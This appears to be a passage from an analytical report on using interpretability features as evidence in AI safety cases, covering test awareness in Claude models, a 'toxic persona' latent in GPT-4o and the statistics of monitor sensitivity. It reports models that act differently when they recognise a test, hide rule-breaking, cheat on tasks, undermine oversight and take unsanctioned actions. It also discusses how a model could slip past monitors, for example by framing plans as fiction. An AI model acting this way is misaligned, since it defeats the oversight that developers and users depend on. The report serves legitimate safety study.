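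A label adds a hypothesis about what the latents capture. Two latents could agree in direction, activation and effect while both respond to persona instructions rather than deception. If both are labeled "deception", a team can test the label by checking whether they are active on lies told without a persona and inactive on honest role-play.

If the measurements agree but the labels differ, the team can do a quick check by having one explainer describe both latents from the same texts. If the labels agree but the activations do not, the team should trust the activations and read the texts that activate only one of the latents.

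## Feature claims in developers' assessments of their own models

Developers have also used features to assess models that they release or sell. They publish the results in research papers and in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model and describe its tests. These assessments are the closest real examples of a developer basing a safety claim on a named latent.

### Awareness of being tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5

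A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every test and still misbehave in use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an attempt to measure this by examining the model's internals. The company believed this was the first such audit of a leading model before release. Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that a scenario looked like a test. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model also recognised tests when it didn't write that, and whether recognising them affected its behaviour.

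The researchers trained one SAE on a middle layer of a snapshot of the model saved partway through post-training. They used it to compare an early snapshot with the final model, ranking latents by how much their average activation had risen on scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. The top ten for one set of scenarios included "fake or suspicious content" and "machine-generated text", but also "colons after JSON field names in schemas". From such lists they picked four latents: "fake or suspicious content", "machine-generated text", "fictional content and entities" and "rationalism and AI safety". They labeled these four by hand after looking at the texts that activated each latent and the words it promoted in the output.

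The researchers added six more latents and four directions made from pairs of prompts. One pair contrasted an assistant undergoing testing with an assistant in an ordinary conversation, and the direction was the difference between the two activations. They then steered the model away from each of the 14 directions in turn on 100 scenarios.

Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in more than 80% of the scenarios and misbehaved in none. Steering away from any of the 14 directions made such mentions less common. Misbehaviour rose to 8–9% at most and was between 0 and 5% for most directions. Ten random latents, applied at the same strength, reduced the mentions less and caused no misbehaviour. This is good evidence that the larger effects did not come merely from disturbing the model.

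Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explains part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models but not all of it, because even the worst result, 9%, was below the older Claude Sonnet 4's 11%. With 100 scenarios, each percentage has a standard error of about three points, so 9% and 11% are too close to support that conclusion. Another set of scenarios about sabotaging research supports it better. Steering raised misbehaviour there from zero to a few percent, while Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time. In scenarios about financial crime, steering caused no misbehaviour.

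The two kinds of direction agree in their effects, which is a form of convergent validity. But the researchers found some of the six extra latents by searching for decoder directions that aligned with the prompt-based ones, so the similarity between them is not independent evidence. Discriminant validity is harder to judge. None of the ten latents has a label about testing an AI, and most of the labels concern fakes, fiction or dreams. Anthropic interprets the latents as supporting awareness of tests, which is plausible because a model could recognise a test by noticing that the scenario is made up. But a monitor built on these latents would probably also activate on novels.

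Using one SAE on several snapshots also raises the problem of invariance. Anthropic checked that reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable, but both are averages over the whole dictionary, so they could hide a change in one latent. Better evidence is that activations hardly changed on ordinary pretraining documents, which makes a general shift in the latents' scale unlikely.

Steering shows what happens when someone suppresses a direction, not how much the direction matters in normal operation. To study normal operation, the researchers took 1,000 responses from an earlier snapshot, because the final model too often mentioned being tested. Among responses that did not mention a test, the activations of the four original latents predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance.

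In the same investigation, Anthropic found no latents related to deception or secrecy among those that had changed during training, and cautioned that the experiments were "far from airtight". The search would miss a deception latent that was equally active in both snapshots. It averaged activations over tokens, so it could also overlook a latent that was strongly active on only a few. It also used a dictionary from a single seed.

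### A "toxic persona" in GPT-4o

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it malicious on unrelated topics, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause in GPT-4o (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They trained a TopK SAE with 2.1 million latents on the base model and used it to examine versions fine-tuned on good or bad advice.

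They narrowed the latents down in three steps:

1. They ranked latents by how much their average activation rose on 44 test questions after fine-tuning on bad data, and kept the top 1,000.
2. They added each latent's decoder direction to the original GPT-4o's activations at a fixed strength, and kept the 40 that produced the most malicious answers.
3. They adjusted the strength for each of the 40, allowing at most 10% incoherent answers, and kept the ten with the largest effect.

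The strongest was latent #10, numbered by its rank in the first step. In ordinary documents, the texts that activated it most were mostly quotations from morally dubious characters. In chat data, it was most active on offensive passages and on attempts to get round the model's rules, especially those that assign the model a character. Its decoder direction promoted words about killing and attacks, and steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a comic villain. The researchers named it "toxic persona". This label has a more careful basis than most latents' labels because it takes into account the latent's effects as well as the texts that activate it.

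Adding the direction made the original model malicious, and subtracting it reduced malice in the fine-tuned models. The change in the latent's activation also separated all the aligned models from all the misaligned ones in the main experiments. The researchers had chosen the latent because its activation rose in many of the same models on the same questions, which partly explains the separation.

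Tests on other models are more informative. The latent's activation rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although malicious answers appeared only once the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. It also rose in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored zero on the main test of malice but deceived users and undermined oversight more often. Wang and colleagues therefore propose using such latents as an early warning.

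However, latent #10 was not very active in some models that gave malicious replies after being fine-tuned on answers written by people. The researchers think this is a different effect, because the malicious replies came with incoherent answers and mostly disappeared when they excluded incoherent models. A monitor that read only latent #10 would still miss these replies.

The developers found a second latent through the model that cheated on programming tasks. This latent was active in conversations where one character lies to another. Steering with this "deception" latent increased false claims about using tools, while steering with the "toxic persona" latent did not. Both names sound like signs of a dishonest model, but the latents had different effects on the same test, which is some evidence of discriminant validity.

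Wang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with different data and seeds, but they do not report a second SAE. This hardly matters for the claim that this direction can make GPT-4o malicious, because the steering experiments test the direction itself. It matters more for their explanation that the model learned a toxic character in pretraining and that bad data brings it out. Another SAE might split the same behaviour among several latents, and in this SAE nine other latents, many of them about sarcasm or fiction, also steered the model towards malice.

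They also acknowledge that the problem was easy. They already knew what the bad behaviour was, a language model could recognise it, and the fine-tuning was short.

### Hidden awareness in later Claude models

Anthropic has since used features for more than a single investigation, for example in its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, released in limited form in April 2026. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the model's system card, Anthropic trained an SAE about two thirds of the way through the network and used gradients to estimate which latents mattered for the model's output. *Section 4b* of the same summary describes an automated pipeline that sampled transcripts during training and checked latents for concepts such as deception, cheating on tasks and awareness of being tested.

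The main finding was that when the model broke rules, latents for concealment and manipulation were often active even if its written reasoning gave no sign of them (*Section 4a*). In the card for Mythos 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic went further, saying that its interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware that such actions are transgressive. But a latent for "rule violation" could be active because the model represents the rule, or because the text describes an action that usually breaks rules. A team could distinguish the two by comparing the same action in settings where it is allowed and where it is forbidden.

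Findings about test awareness have also become more common. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. According to Digital Applied (2026), a commercial summary of the Mythos 5 card, the model had hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where cheating was a high risk. This awareness affected how the model presented its work, but not the code.

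For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic reported a score based on whole transcripts. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge then rates the evidence of test awareness from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more means the readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice. The share of transcripts rated 6 or more was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, as quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

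The 43% excludes transcripts in which the model recognised a test but the recognition had no link to a choice, because those score 5 at most. The comparison between models also assumes that the investigator finds awareness equally well in each. If awareness shaped a choice in half of the transcripts for both Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, an investigator who found 72% of the cases in one and 86% in the other would produce the reported 36% and 43%. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5 did provide such an estimate.

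| Model | Claim | How researchers chose the features | Test of effects | What they repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Recognising tests explains part of its good behaviour | Rise in activation during training, then labels; others ad hoc | Steering away from 14 directions | Another method and an earlier snapshot, but no second seed |
| GPT-4o | A "toxic persona" latent controls emergent misalignment | Rise in activation after fine-tuning, then steering | Steering in both directions | Many fine-tuned models, but no second SAE |
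| Claude Mythos Preview | Concealment is represented even when the reasoning gives no sign of it | Concepts of interest, such as deception | Gradient estimates | A second method that describes activations in words |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Test awareness shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts | An investigator's reading of each transcript | Judge's rating, with no estimate of the overall effect | The same score for three earlier models |

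### The first misalignment risk report

A safety case has to combine the findings that a system card lists into an argument. Anthropic first tried this for misalignment in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and judged it very low but not completely negligible. They called the document a risk report because they were describing the existing risk, not arguing that it met a level set in advance.

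In a talk a month later, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) described a different original plan, with three largely independent arguments: the model is not capable of catastrophic sabotage, it does not intend any, and the company would notice and stop an attempt. Interpretability would have been part of the second argument.

Such a plan is appealing because if each argument has a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is only 0.1%. Bowman said that none of the three was strong enough for this. The argument from capability was dubious because current models, without monitoring, can already "do a lot of quite scary things". The argument about intent almost worked, and Bowman was fairly convinced that the models had no hidden malign intentions, but the team could not rule out rare cases in which something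 in the context makes a model depart from its usual character. The third argument required monitoring infrastructure that neither Anthropic nor its competitors fully had.

The plan failed because the separate arguments were weak, not because they shared errors. Suppose the capability argument is worthless and the monitoring argument has a 50% chance of being wrong. The chance that everything fails is then 5%, and most of the protection comes from the argument about intent. This makes evidence from inside the model more important, but that evidence would have to rule out rare failures, which a latent's average activation is poorly suited to finding.

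Bowman and colleagues listed nine pathways to catastrophe, such as a model stealing its own weights or tampering with safety research. They defended a few dozen smaller claims about Opus 4 and the company's safeguards, then wrote a couple of pages on each pathway to show how the claims combined. The work took about six months, mostly spent gathering information, such as who would see a suspicious action and how quickly they would respond. The team was moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. They did not think these two points were enough on their own.

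Interpretability seems to have contributed little to the case. Bowman mentioned it mostly as something to improve, saying the exercise had shown how a method the company had not been prioritising could make part of the case much stronger.

### What later risk reports rest on

Later reports kept the division into pathways. The report for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has eight, and Anthropic assesses each separately after describing its monitoring and security. Anthropic's broader risk report from the same month has about one page on "exploratory interpretability investigations", one of at least seven subsections under a single claim. Other subsections cover tests of sabotage skills, studies of whether written reasoning is faithful, and exercises with deliberately misaligned models. The evidence in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview begins with how people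 use the models, experience with earlier models, and checks on the training data.

Model behaviour, rather than the activation of a latent, changed Anthropic's conclusion about risk, which is the clearest sign of what carries weight in its assessments. In the September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in one set of tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. The rating was still "low" for Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed in a review of that model's card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

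Outside reviewers have had varying access to the evidence. METR, an evaluation nonprofit, received the unredacted pilot report and could put questions to many parts of the company. It endorsed the report's conclusion but disagreed on some details. METR also received an unredacted report for Opus 4.6. But *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the August 2026 report, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of that document. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers expect different terms in future.

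Readers outside the company can check even less of the evidence about features, because developers usually publish neither the dictionaries nor the weights of these models. Nobody else can then train a second SAE, look for texts on which the "fake or suspicious content" latent fails, or see which latents the researchers considered and dropped. However, these studies measure effects in the systems that people use, which experiments on small open models cannot do.

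## How much agreement a safety case should require

In the risk reports in the previous section, features are one kind of evidence among many. A developer could instead make features the main evidence. Roger Grosse of Anthropic outlined such a safety case in 2024, and researchers discussed it in the LessWrong forum thread *Anthropic Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*.

### A safety case built on features

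Grosse wrote the sketch for models at AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4), a level of Anthropic's safety policy at which the company might no longer be able to argue that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. Such a model might sabotage the company's work or undermine its oversight. The sketch was not an official plan, and Grosse wrote that neither it nor two alternatives, which do not depend on features, "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk". It has four steps:

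1. The developer trains a dictionary on the model's activations, using an SAE or a similar method, and looks for worrying latents (which Grosse calls features). It can read automatic explanations, or check which latents become active when someone instructs or steers the model to misbehave.
2. It sorts these latents into two groups. "Features of high concern", such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan, should almost never be active in normal use. Features of medium concern, such as deception, are a problem only in some contexts.
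3. It tests the latents on model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately made to misbehave. If switching off a latent stops the misbehaviour, the developer counts the latent as a cause. A red team also tries to build a model that misbehaves without setting off the monitoring.
4. It monitors the latents in use and analyses any session that sets off an alarm. If features of high concern activate "more than a handful of times", inside or outside the company, it withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.

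The developer concludes that the model cannot commit sabotage without triggering the monitoring. This conclusion also assumes that a model cannot learn to hide its own activations unless training rewards it. Grosse noted that a real safety case would have to justify that assumption. One commenter proposed a test that researchers could already run, in which they ask Claude to write a travel guide to San Francisco while keeping its Golden Gate Bridge latent as inactive as possible, and see whether larger models do better.

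The withdrawal rule depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If a model has 100 million conversations and a latent wrongly activates in one conversation per million, the company will see about 100 false alarms even if the model is harmless. To expect no more than five, it needs a false-alarm rate of at most one in 20 million. Raising the alarm threshold would lower the rate, but the monitor would miss more real cases. The rule must also name a particular dictionary, because a latent with the same label in another dictionary may have a different threshold and activate ten times as often.

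A year later, Anthropic wrote that it had published sketches of such arguments but had never prepared a complete case. Its pilot risk report used no interpretability methods, according to *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk*.

### Objections to the sketch

The interpretability researcher Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill asked how a developer would find features of high concern. An SAE generally learns only latents that are active on some of its training inputs, and these features should almost never be active in normal use. The developer therefore needs other inputs, and Goldowsky-Dill considered several options. The developer could train the SAE on the base model and hope that the latents still work after safety training. It could use transcripts of harmful behaviour that the model did not write itself. It could prompt the model to behave badly, but developers want a model that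 won't take catastrophic actions even when told to. It could also steer the model towards bad behaviour, but it isn't clear how to apply latents learned on a steered model to the unsteered one.

All of these require a latent to work in a population where nobody has tested it. Goldowsky-Dill thought researchers could probably gather enough evidence to show that this is likely, but not enough to be highly confident. Features of medium concern are easier, because a team can study deception when the model plays the party game Mafia, then check whether the same latent activates when the model assures someone that code with a hidden backdoor is safe.

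Grosse agreed that finding the features was an open problem and might not be achievable, and suggested that a rule could combine several latents if no single one is a clear enough sign. For example, an alarm could require that a latent for harmful intent is active and that latents for attributing the thoughts to a fictional character are not. This would reduce false alarms on novels but add a way to miss real cases. If the intent latent catches 90% of real plans and the fiction latent is wrongly active in 20% of them, independently of the first, the combined rule catches only 72%. A model that framed its real plans as fiction could avoid triggering the alarm altogether.

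Another commenter objected to the inference from the model organisms. If switching off a latent stops one model's sabotage, that model needed the latent, but another model might commit sabotage without it. Someone replied that the inference would be fairly convincing if the feature were necessary in every case of misbehaviour across a diverse and realistic set of model organisms, and if researchers found it with very little searching on those cases. That person would then be more than 80% confident that the feature would catch any particular attempt. Catching 80% of attempts cuts the risk by a factor of five, as long as each alarm leads to convincing evidence and a shutdown. But the same person thought researchers were unlikely to find such a feature.

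The condition about searching matters because dictionaries are large. Suppose each of 100,000 latents has a 5% chance of passing the test on any one model organism by luck. If the organisms are independent, about a dozen latents will pass on all three by luck.

The sketch used three model organisms, which Joshua Clymer, the lead author of an early framework for AI safety cases, thought was far too few. He roughly estimated that after three successes, the monitoring would still have a one-third chance of failing completely in real use. That seems about right. If every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, three successes in a row leave a 20% chance of failure on the next model, and the usual 95% bound excludes only failure rates above 63%. These figures also assume that the real model resembles the model organisms.

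### What each kind of claim needs

The sketch goes wrong partly because it uses evidence for one kind of claim to support another. The following table proposes a way to keep the kinds of claim separate, though it is not an established standard. It applies the psychometric levels to the claims a safety case might make about a feature.

| Claim | What the measurements must share | What an assessor should look for |
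|---|---|---|
| The model represents deception | The same structure | A different method, using separate examples, picks out the same texts and ignores fiction |
| The representation is stronger in one condition than in another | Also the same slope | Adding a known amount of deception raises the score by the same amount |
| It stays below an alarm level | Also the same zero point, with known sensitivity | The share of known lies that the monitor catches at that level |
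| Altering it removes a behaviour | The same effect | Interventions on this direction in this model, compared with random directions |
| The model has no such feature | Completeness, which agreement cannot supply | Evidence that the search would have found the feature |

Two methods can support a claim that a representation exists without agreeing on scale or on a cut-off. A modest correlation between them can be enough if it is well above the correlation between unrelated latents, and if neither method responds as strongly to role-play as to genuine cases. Training the same SAE again with a second seed adds little evidence.

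Claims about a rise need more care, because the size of the rise depends on the latent. Suppose deception increases from 1.5 to 2 between two conditions, and three latents follow it without error:

| Latent | Activation before | Activation after | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 1, threshold 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Slope 1, threshold 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Slope 2, threshold 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2 |

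If a developer writes that deception "rose sixfold", that figure mostly reflects the latent's threshold. Latents with the same slope agree on the difference between two measurements if both are above the threshold. If deception instead rose from 0 to 0.9, none of the three latents would show any change.

Equal slopes are enough when both conditions belong to one population, such as one model's English chats with and without a certain instruction. When the conditions are two snapshots of a model, the zero point matters too. If fine-tuning adds 0.3 to a latent's activation on every text that activates it, the latent will seem to have detected more deception even if deception has not increased.

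Interventions have their own row because two directions can detect deception equally well and still have opposite effects, as Bajwa and Poesio's did. In *Safety cases at AISI*, the UK AI Security Institute draws a related distinction between using interpretability only to detect misalignment and using it to remove it. A developer who wants to do both has to validate the direction separately for each use. Sample size also matters, because a behaviour that does not occur in 100 scenarios after an intervention could still occur in about 3% of such scenarios.

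Grosse's model organisms give evidence about effects. The conclusion that no sabotage can happen without an alarm belongs in the bottom row, because it requires that no other route to sabotage exists.

### What a silent monitor rules out

Suppose a monitor has raised no alarms in 1,000,000 conversations. Let p be the true share of conversations with deception and s the monitor's sensitivity, which is the share of deceptive conversations it catches. If the n conversations are independent and there are no false alarms, the chance of complete silence is

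(1 − ps)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For small p it is approximately

p = 3 / (n·s)

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.0. For a perfect detector, the bound is 3 deceptive conversations in a million. For a detector that catches 30%, it is 10 in a million. If the model goes on to have 100 million conversations, a rate of 10 in a million means 1,000 deceptive ones, and the monitor would miss about 700 of them.

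Developers also have to estimate the sensitivity. If they tested the monitor on 20 known lies and it caught six, the estimate is 30%, but the true figure could be as low as 14%. The bound then rises to about 21 in a million. Another million silent conversations would halve it, to about 11 in a million. Testing on more lies instead would also lower it, but not below 10 in a million if the monitor kept catching 30% of them. Without such tests, the monitor's silence sets no bound, because it might catch nothing.

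The estimate applies to one latent at one alarm level. Suppose the developer retrains the SAE and the new latent has the same direction but the higher threshold from the English and Serbian example, so it misses 58% of the lies the old one caught. Its sensitivity is 0.3 × 0.42, or about 13%, and the same million silent conversations support a weaker bound of 24 in a million.

The formula also assumes that the test lies resemble the deception the monitor will need to detect. AISI notes that a failed search for problems is evidence of safety only if there are reasons to trust the search, such as a red team with enough skill and incentive to succeed. The size of the million-conversation sample also doesn't help if the model deceives people only in a situation that none of those conversations included.

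### Whether a second monitor adds protection

A developer may run two monitors based on different methods and raise an alarm if either responds. Suppose each misses a share m of real cases, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The share that both miss is

m² + ρ·m(1 − m)

If each monitor misses 10% of cases (m = 10%) and the misses are independent, both monitors miss 1% of cases. If the misses correlate at 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. Adding the second monitor then cuts missed cases roughly in half, whereas an independent one would cut them to a tenth.

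A developer can measure this directly by running both monitors on the same known lies. Among 200 lies, independent monitors would both miss about two, and monitors with a correlation of 0.5 would both miss about 11. With only 20 lies, the expected numbers are 0.2 and 1.1, too close to tell apart. The test must also use lies that neither team used to build its monitor.

The relevant correlation is between the monitors' misses, and the correlation between their scores can be a poor guide to it. Two monitors may score most texts very similarly but miss different lies near the alarm threshold. Monitors whose scores correlate weakly overall may both miss every lie told in Serbian.

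In a safety case, the developer cannot consistently claim the full benefit of both applying the first team's tests to the second team's monitor and counting the monitors as two layers of protection. Applying the tests to both requires the two "deception" components to behave alike, including in which lies they miss, but counting the monitors as two layers requires them to miss different lies. If the components are perfectly interchangeable, the second monitor adds no protection, and if their misses are independent, it is valuable but needs its own tests.

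### Why agreement cannot establish absence

One could try to use the overlap between two methods to estimate how many features both have missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly. They mark one catch, release it, and count the marked fish in a second catch. If two methods each find 900 features and have 810 in common, the estimated total is 900 × 900 / 810 = 1,000. Together they have found 990, so about ten remain.

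This works only if the methods miss features independently. Suppose a model has 1,000 features, each method misses 100, and the misses correlate at 0.5. The methods then have 855 features in common and find 945 between them. The formula estimates a total of 947, which implies that only two features remain to be found, but 55 do. When the methods miss more of the same features, they agree better and the list looks more complete.

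If neither method can find a feature, perhaps because it does not lie along a straight direction, the overlap between their results will not reveal it.

Deliberately creating the feature and checking whether the search finds it can help. The red team in Grosse's sketch does this when it builds a misbehaving model and challenges another team to catch it. If that team succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts, the developer can estimate how sensitive the search is to features like the planted ones. The safety case can then replace "no such feature exists" with the weaker claim that a search which finds 90% of planted features did not find this one. That claim still depends on how well the planted features represent real ones, but an assessor can at least examine how the red team chose them.

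### Fixed cut-offs

A regulator might prefer a simple rule, such as a correlation of at least 0.9 between two methods. A fixed cut-off makes reports comparable, and a company cannot lower it after a disappointing result. According to Feakins and colleagues, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) suggested turning safety-case arguments into hard standards. Feakins and colleagues object that hard standards are rigid, while a safety case should change with the system and its setting. Safety cases come from a style of regulation that sets goals and lets developers argue for their way of meeting them.

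The familiar thresholds (Nunnally's 0.9 for reliability, 0.95 for factor loadings and 0.7 for decoder directions) are also hard to defend as requirements for AI safety, because none of them was based on the harm of missing a dangerous behaviour.

A cut-off also gives little protection if the developer can keep testing latents until one passes. Suppose a latent that does not track deception has a 20% chance of passing some test by luck. A team that tries ten such latents and reports the best has an 89% chance of finding at least one that passes. The standard would therefore have to specify how the developer searches for latents as well as the cut-off.

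The opposite approach, letting each developer decide for itself what counts as agreement, is worse. In their proposal for auditing interpretability, Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right and that their results couldn't be compared because their methods differed. An assessor who had only one of the first two studies would have had no reason to doubt it.

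Lan and colleagues recommend minimal guidelines, each with a logical and an empirical justification, and warn against treating them as a checklist that proves a study correct. One of their precedents, a standard for microarray experiments in biology, specifies what researchers must report so that others can interpret, repeat and compare the results, but doesn't require a particular result. That seems the right model for claims about features for now, since nobody yet knows what level of agreement predicts that a monitor will work.

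The developer can still commit to a number in advance, as long as the number follows from the claim. If the developer wants to show that fewer than 5 conversations in a million are deceptive and expects a million silent conversations, the formula above requires a sensitivity of at least 60%. An assessor can check that calculation and separately dispute the threshold of 5 in a million.

### Requirements that rise with the stakes

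Other industries already derive requirements from the size of the risk. Feakins and colleagues describe safety integrity levels, where a risk assessment determines a target level, and that level determines how much a safeguard must reduce the risk. They note that engineers have long had reservations about these levels, but they think equivalent standards for frontier AI would be worth developing.

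For a monitor, the required reduction translates into a maximum share of missed cases, provided that every alarm leads to an effective response. The right-hand column gives the number of independent test cases the monitor must catch without a single miss to demonstrate that share with 95% confidence:

| Required reduction in risk | Largest acceptable share of misses | Test cases, with no misses |
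|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 20% | 14 |
| 10 times | 10% | 29 |
| 100 times | 1% | 299 |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 2,995 |

Two monitors that each have a 10% miss rate together cut the risk by a factor of 100 if their misses are independent, but only by a factor of about 18 if the misses correlate at 0.5. At that correlation, multiplying the two tenfold reductions would overstate the protection more than fivefold.

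Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, also argue that rigour must increase with the stakes of a decision. They use the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea of a "felicitous falsehood", a simplification that is not strictly true but is true enough for its purpose. For example, "This latent represents deception" may be true enough for a researcher choosing which transcripts to read first, but not for a company that will stop reading transcripts whenever the latent is inactive, because every lie the latent misses will then go unread.

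This approach is better than a single cut-off, but it requires the most evidence for catastrophic behaviours, where the least is available. There may be no real examples of such a behaviour, let alone 299 independent ones. Bowman gave this lack of data as a reason for calling Anthropic's document a risk report rather than a safety case. In many other fields, "safety case" implies methods that draw on decades of experience with frequency statistics, which AI safety does not have.

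Developers can build artificial cases, but 299 variations on one kind of sabotage are not 299 independent tests, so the table gives only a minimum. At present, a feature-based monitor alone can hardly justify a 1,000-fold reduction. To justify one, the developer would also need safeguards that fail for different reasons, such as limits on what the model can access.

The basic calculation is also hard to use when the stakes are extreme. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a risk is its probability times its severity, even a negligible chance of human extinction appears infinite. British safety regulation avoids this by requiring a risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that the developer must keep reducing it until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Under this principle, a developer would need a good reason to skip an easy test of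 a feature, such as running an existing set of lies through the compressed version of a model. Retraining a very large dictionary 20 times might be excessive for a monitor that the developer has tested directly, but not for a claim that the model lacks some feature.

### Monitors that make no claim about sameness

A developer could avoid most of these questions by making no claim about what the monitor represents. In Grosse's sketch, a classifier could replace the features of high concern. It could use latents, the model's written reasoning, the model's actions, or all three. The developer would test it on model organisms as before. If the classifier catches 95% of attempted sabotage with few false alarms, it doesn't seem to matter whether another method finds the same direction.

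For a frozen monitor on familiar kinds of text, only sensitivity and the false-alarm rate matter, and the developer can measure both without a second SAE. Requiring two methods to agree could even lead a company to discard a good monitor because no other method reproduces it.

Lan and colleagues consider a general form of this position, that good practical results are enough. They reply that somebody has to define a good result, and that a benchmark may rest on fragile assumptions or leave out important cases. Monitors have this problem because the behaviour in their tests is rarely the behaviour the developer fears. Researchers test a monitor on a model they have told to lie or trained to insert backdoors, then rely on the monitor to catch a model that has come to do these things without being told or deliberately trained to. Even a developer who never mentions features therefore depends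 on measurement invariance, the assumption that the monitor's score relates to deception in the same way in both cases.

A team that uses a behavioural test doesn't need to show that two methods agree, but it still needs to show that its monitor works the same way in two populations. Interpretability can sometimes help with this. If the monitor depends on a direction that also encodes persona instructions, the team has a specific reason to expect failure on lies told without a persona and can test for it. A black-box classifier with the same accuracy would give the team less information about where it might fail.

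Feakins and colleagues also warn against relying on tests at the end of development. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because the planes didn't crash during testing. A monitor's test record should therefore be one part of an argument that also covers how the developer trained the model, responds to alarms and acts after an update.

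### What a developer should report

The following list combines the requirements above with the checks for auditors in Lan and colleagues and the demand by Barrett and colleagues that decision-makers state what they do not understand. An assessor should expect the first seven items for any claim that rests on a feature:

1. The exact claim, the decision that depends on it, and what else in the safety case fails if it is wrong.
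2. The method, the layer, the training text, the seed, the size and sparsity of the dictionary, and the identity of the latent or direction.
3. How the team chose it: how many candidates it examined, which examples it used, and what it tried and dropped.
4. Results of the same procedure on random directions and on a model with random weights.
5. Results on held-out texts that the team did not pick by hand, including the failures, and on texts that a faulty measure would confuse with the target, such as fiction, sarcasm and honest discussion of lying.
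6. Which outsiders had access to the model and the dictionary, what they repeated, and whether the company could veto or edit their findings.
7. What the team does not understand about the feature, and whether this matters for the decision.

The remaining items depend on the claim:

8. If the case cites agreement between methods: the examples, text and training objectives that the methods share, the matching rule with its chance level, and the correlation within deceptive and honest texts separately.
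9. If it compares two conditions, languages or models: evidence about slopes and zero points, from texts with equal or known amounts of the feature in each.
10. If it relies on a monitor's silence: the alarm level, the number of known cases tested, the share caught with a confidence interval, the false-alarm rate, and an analysis of the misses that checks whether other latents carried the information.
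11. If it counts two monitors as separate safeguards: the number of known cases that both missed.
12. If it relies on an intervention: the strength, the tokens, the effect of random directions at the same strength, any damage to other abilities, and how often the behaviour remained.
13. If it claims that a feature is absent: how many planted features the same search found, who planted them, and how closely they resemble the feature in question.
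14. If the claim is to remain in force after release: the changes that would require new tests, such as retraining the dictionary, compressing the model or adding a language, and the name of the person who has accepted the remaining risk.
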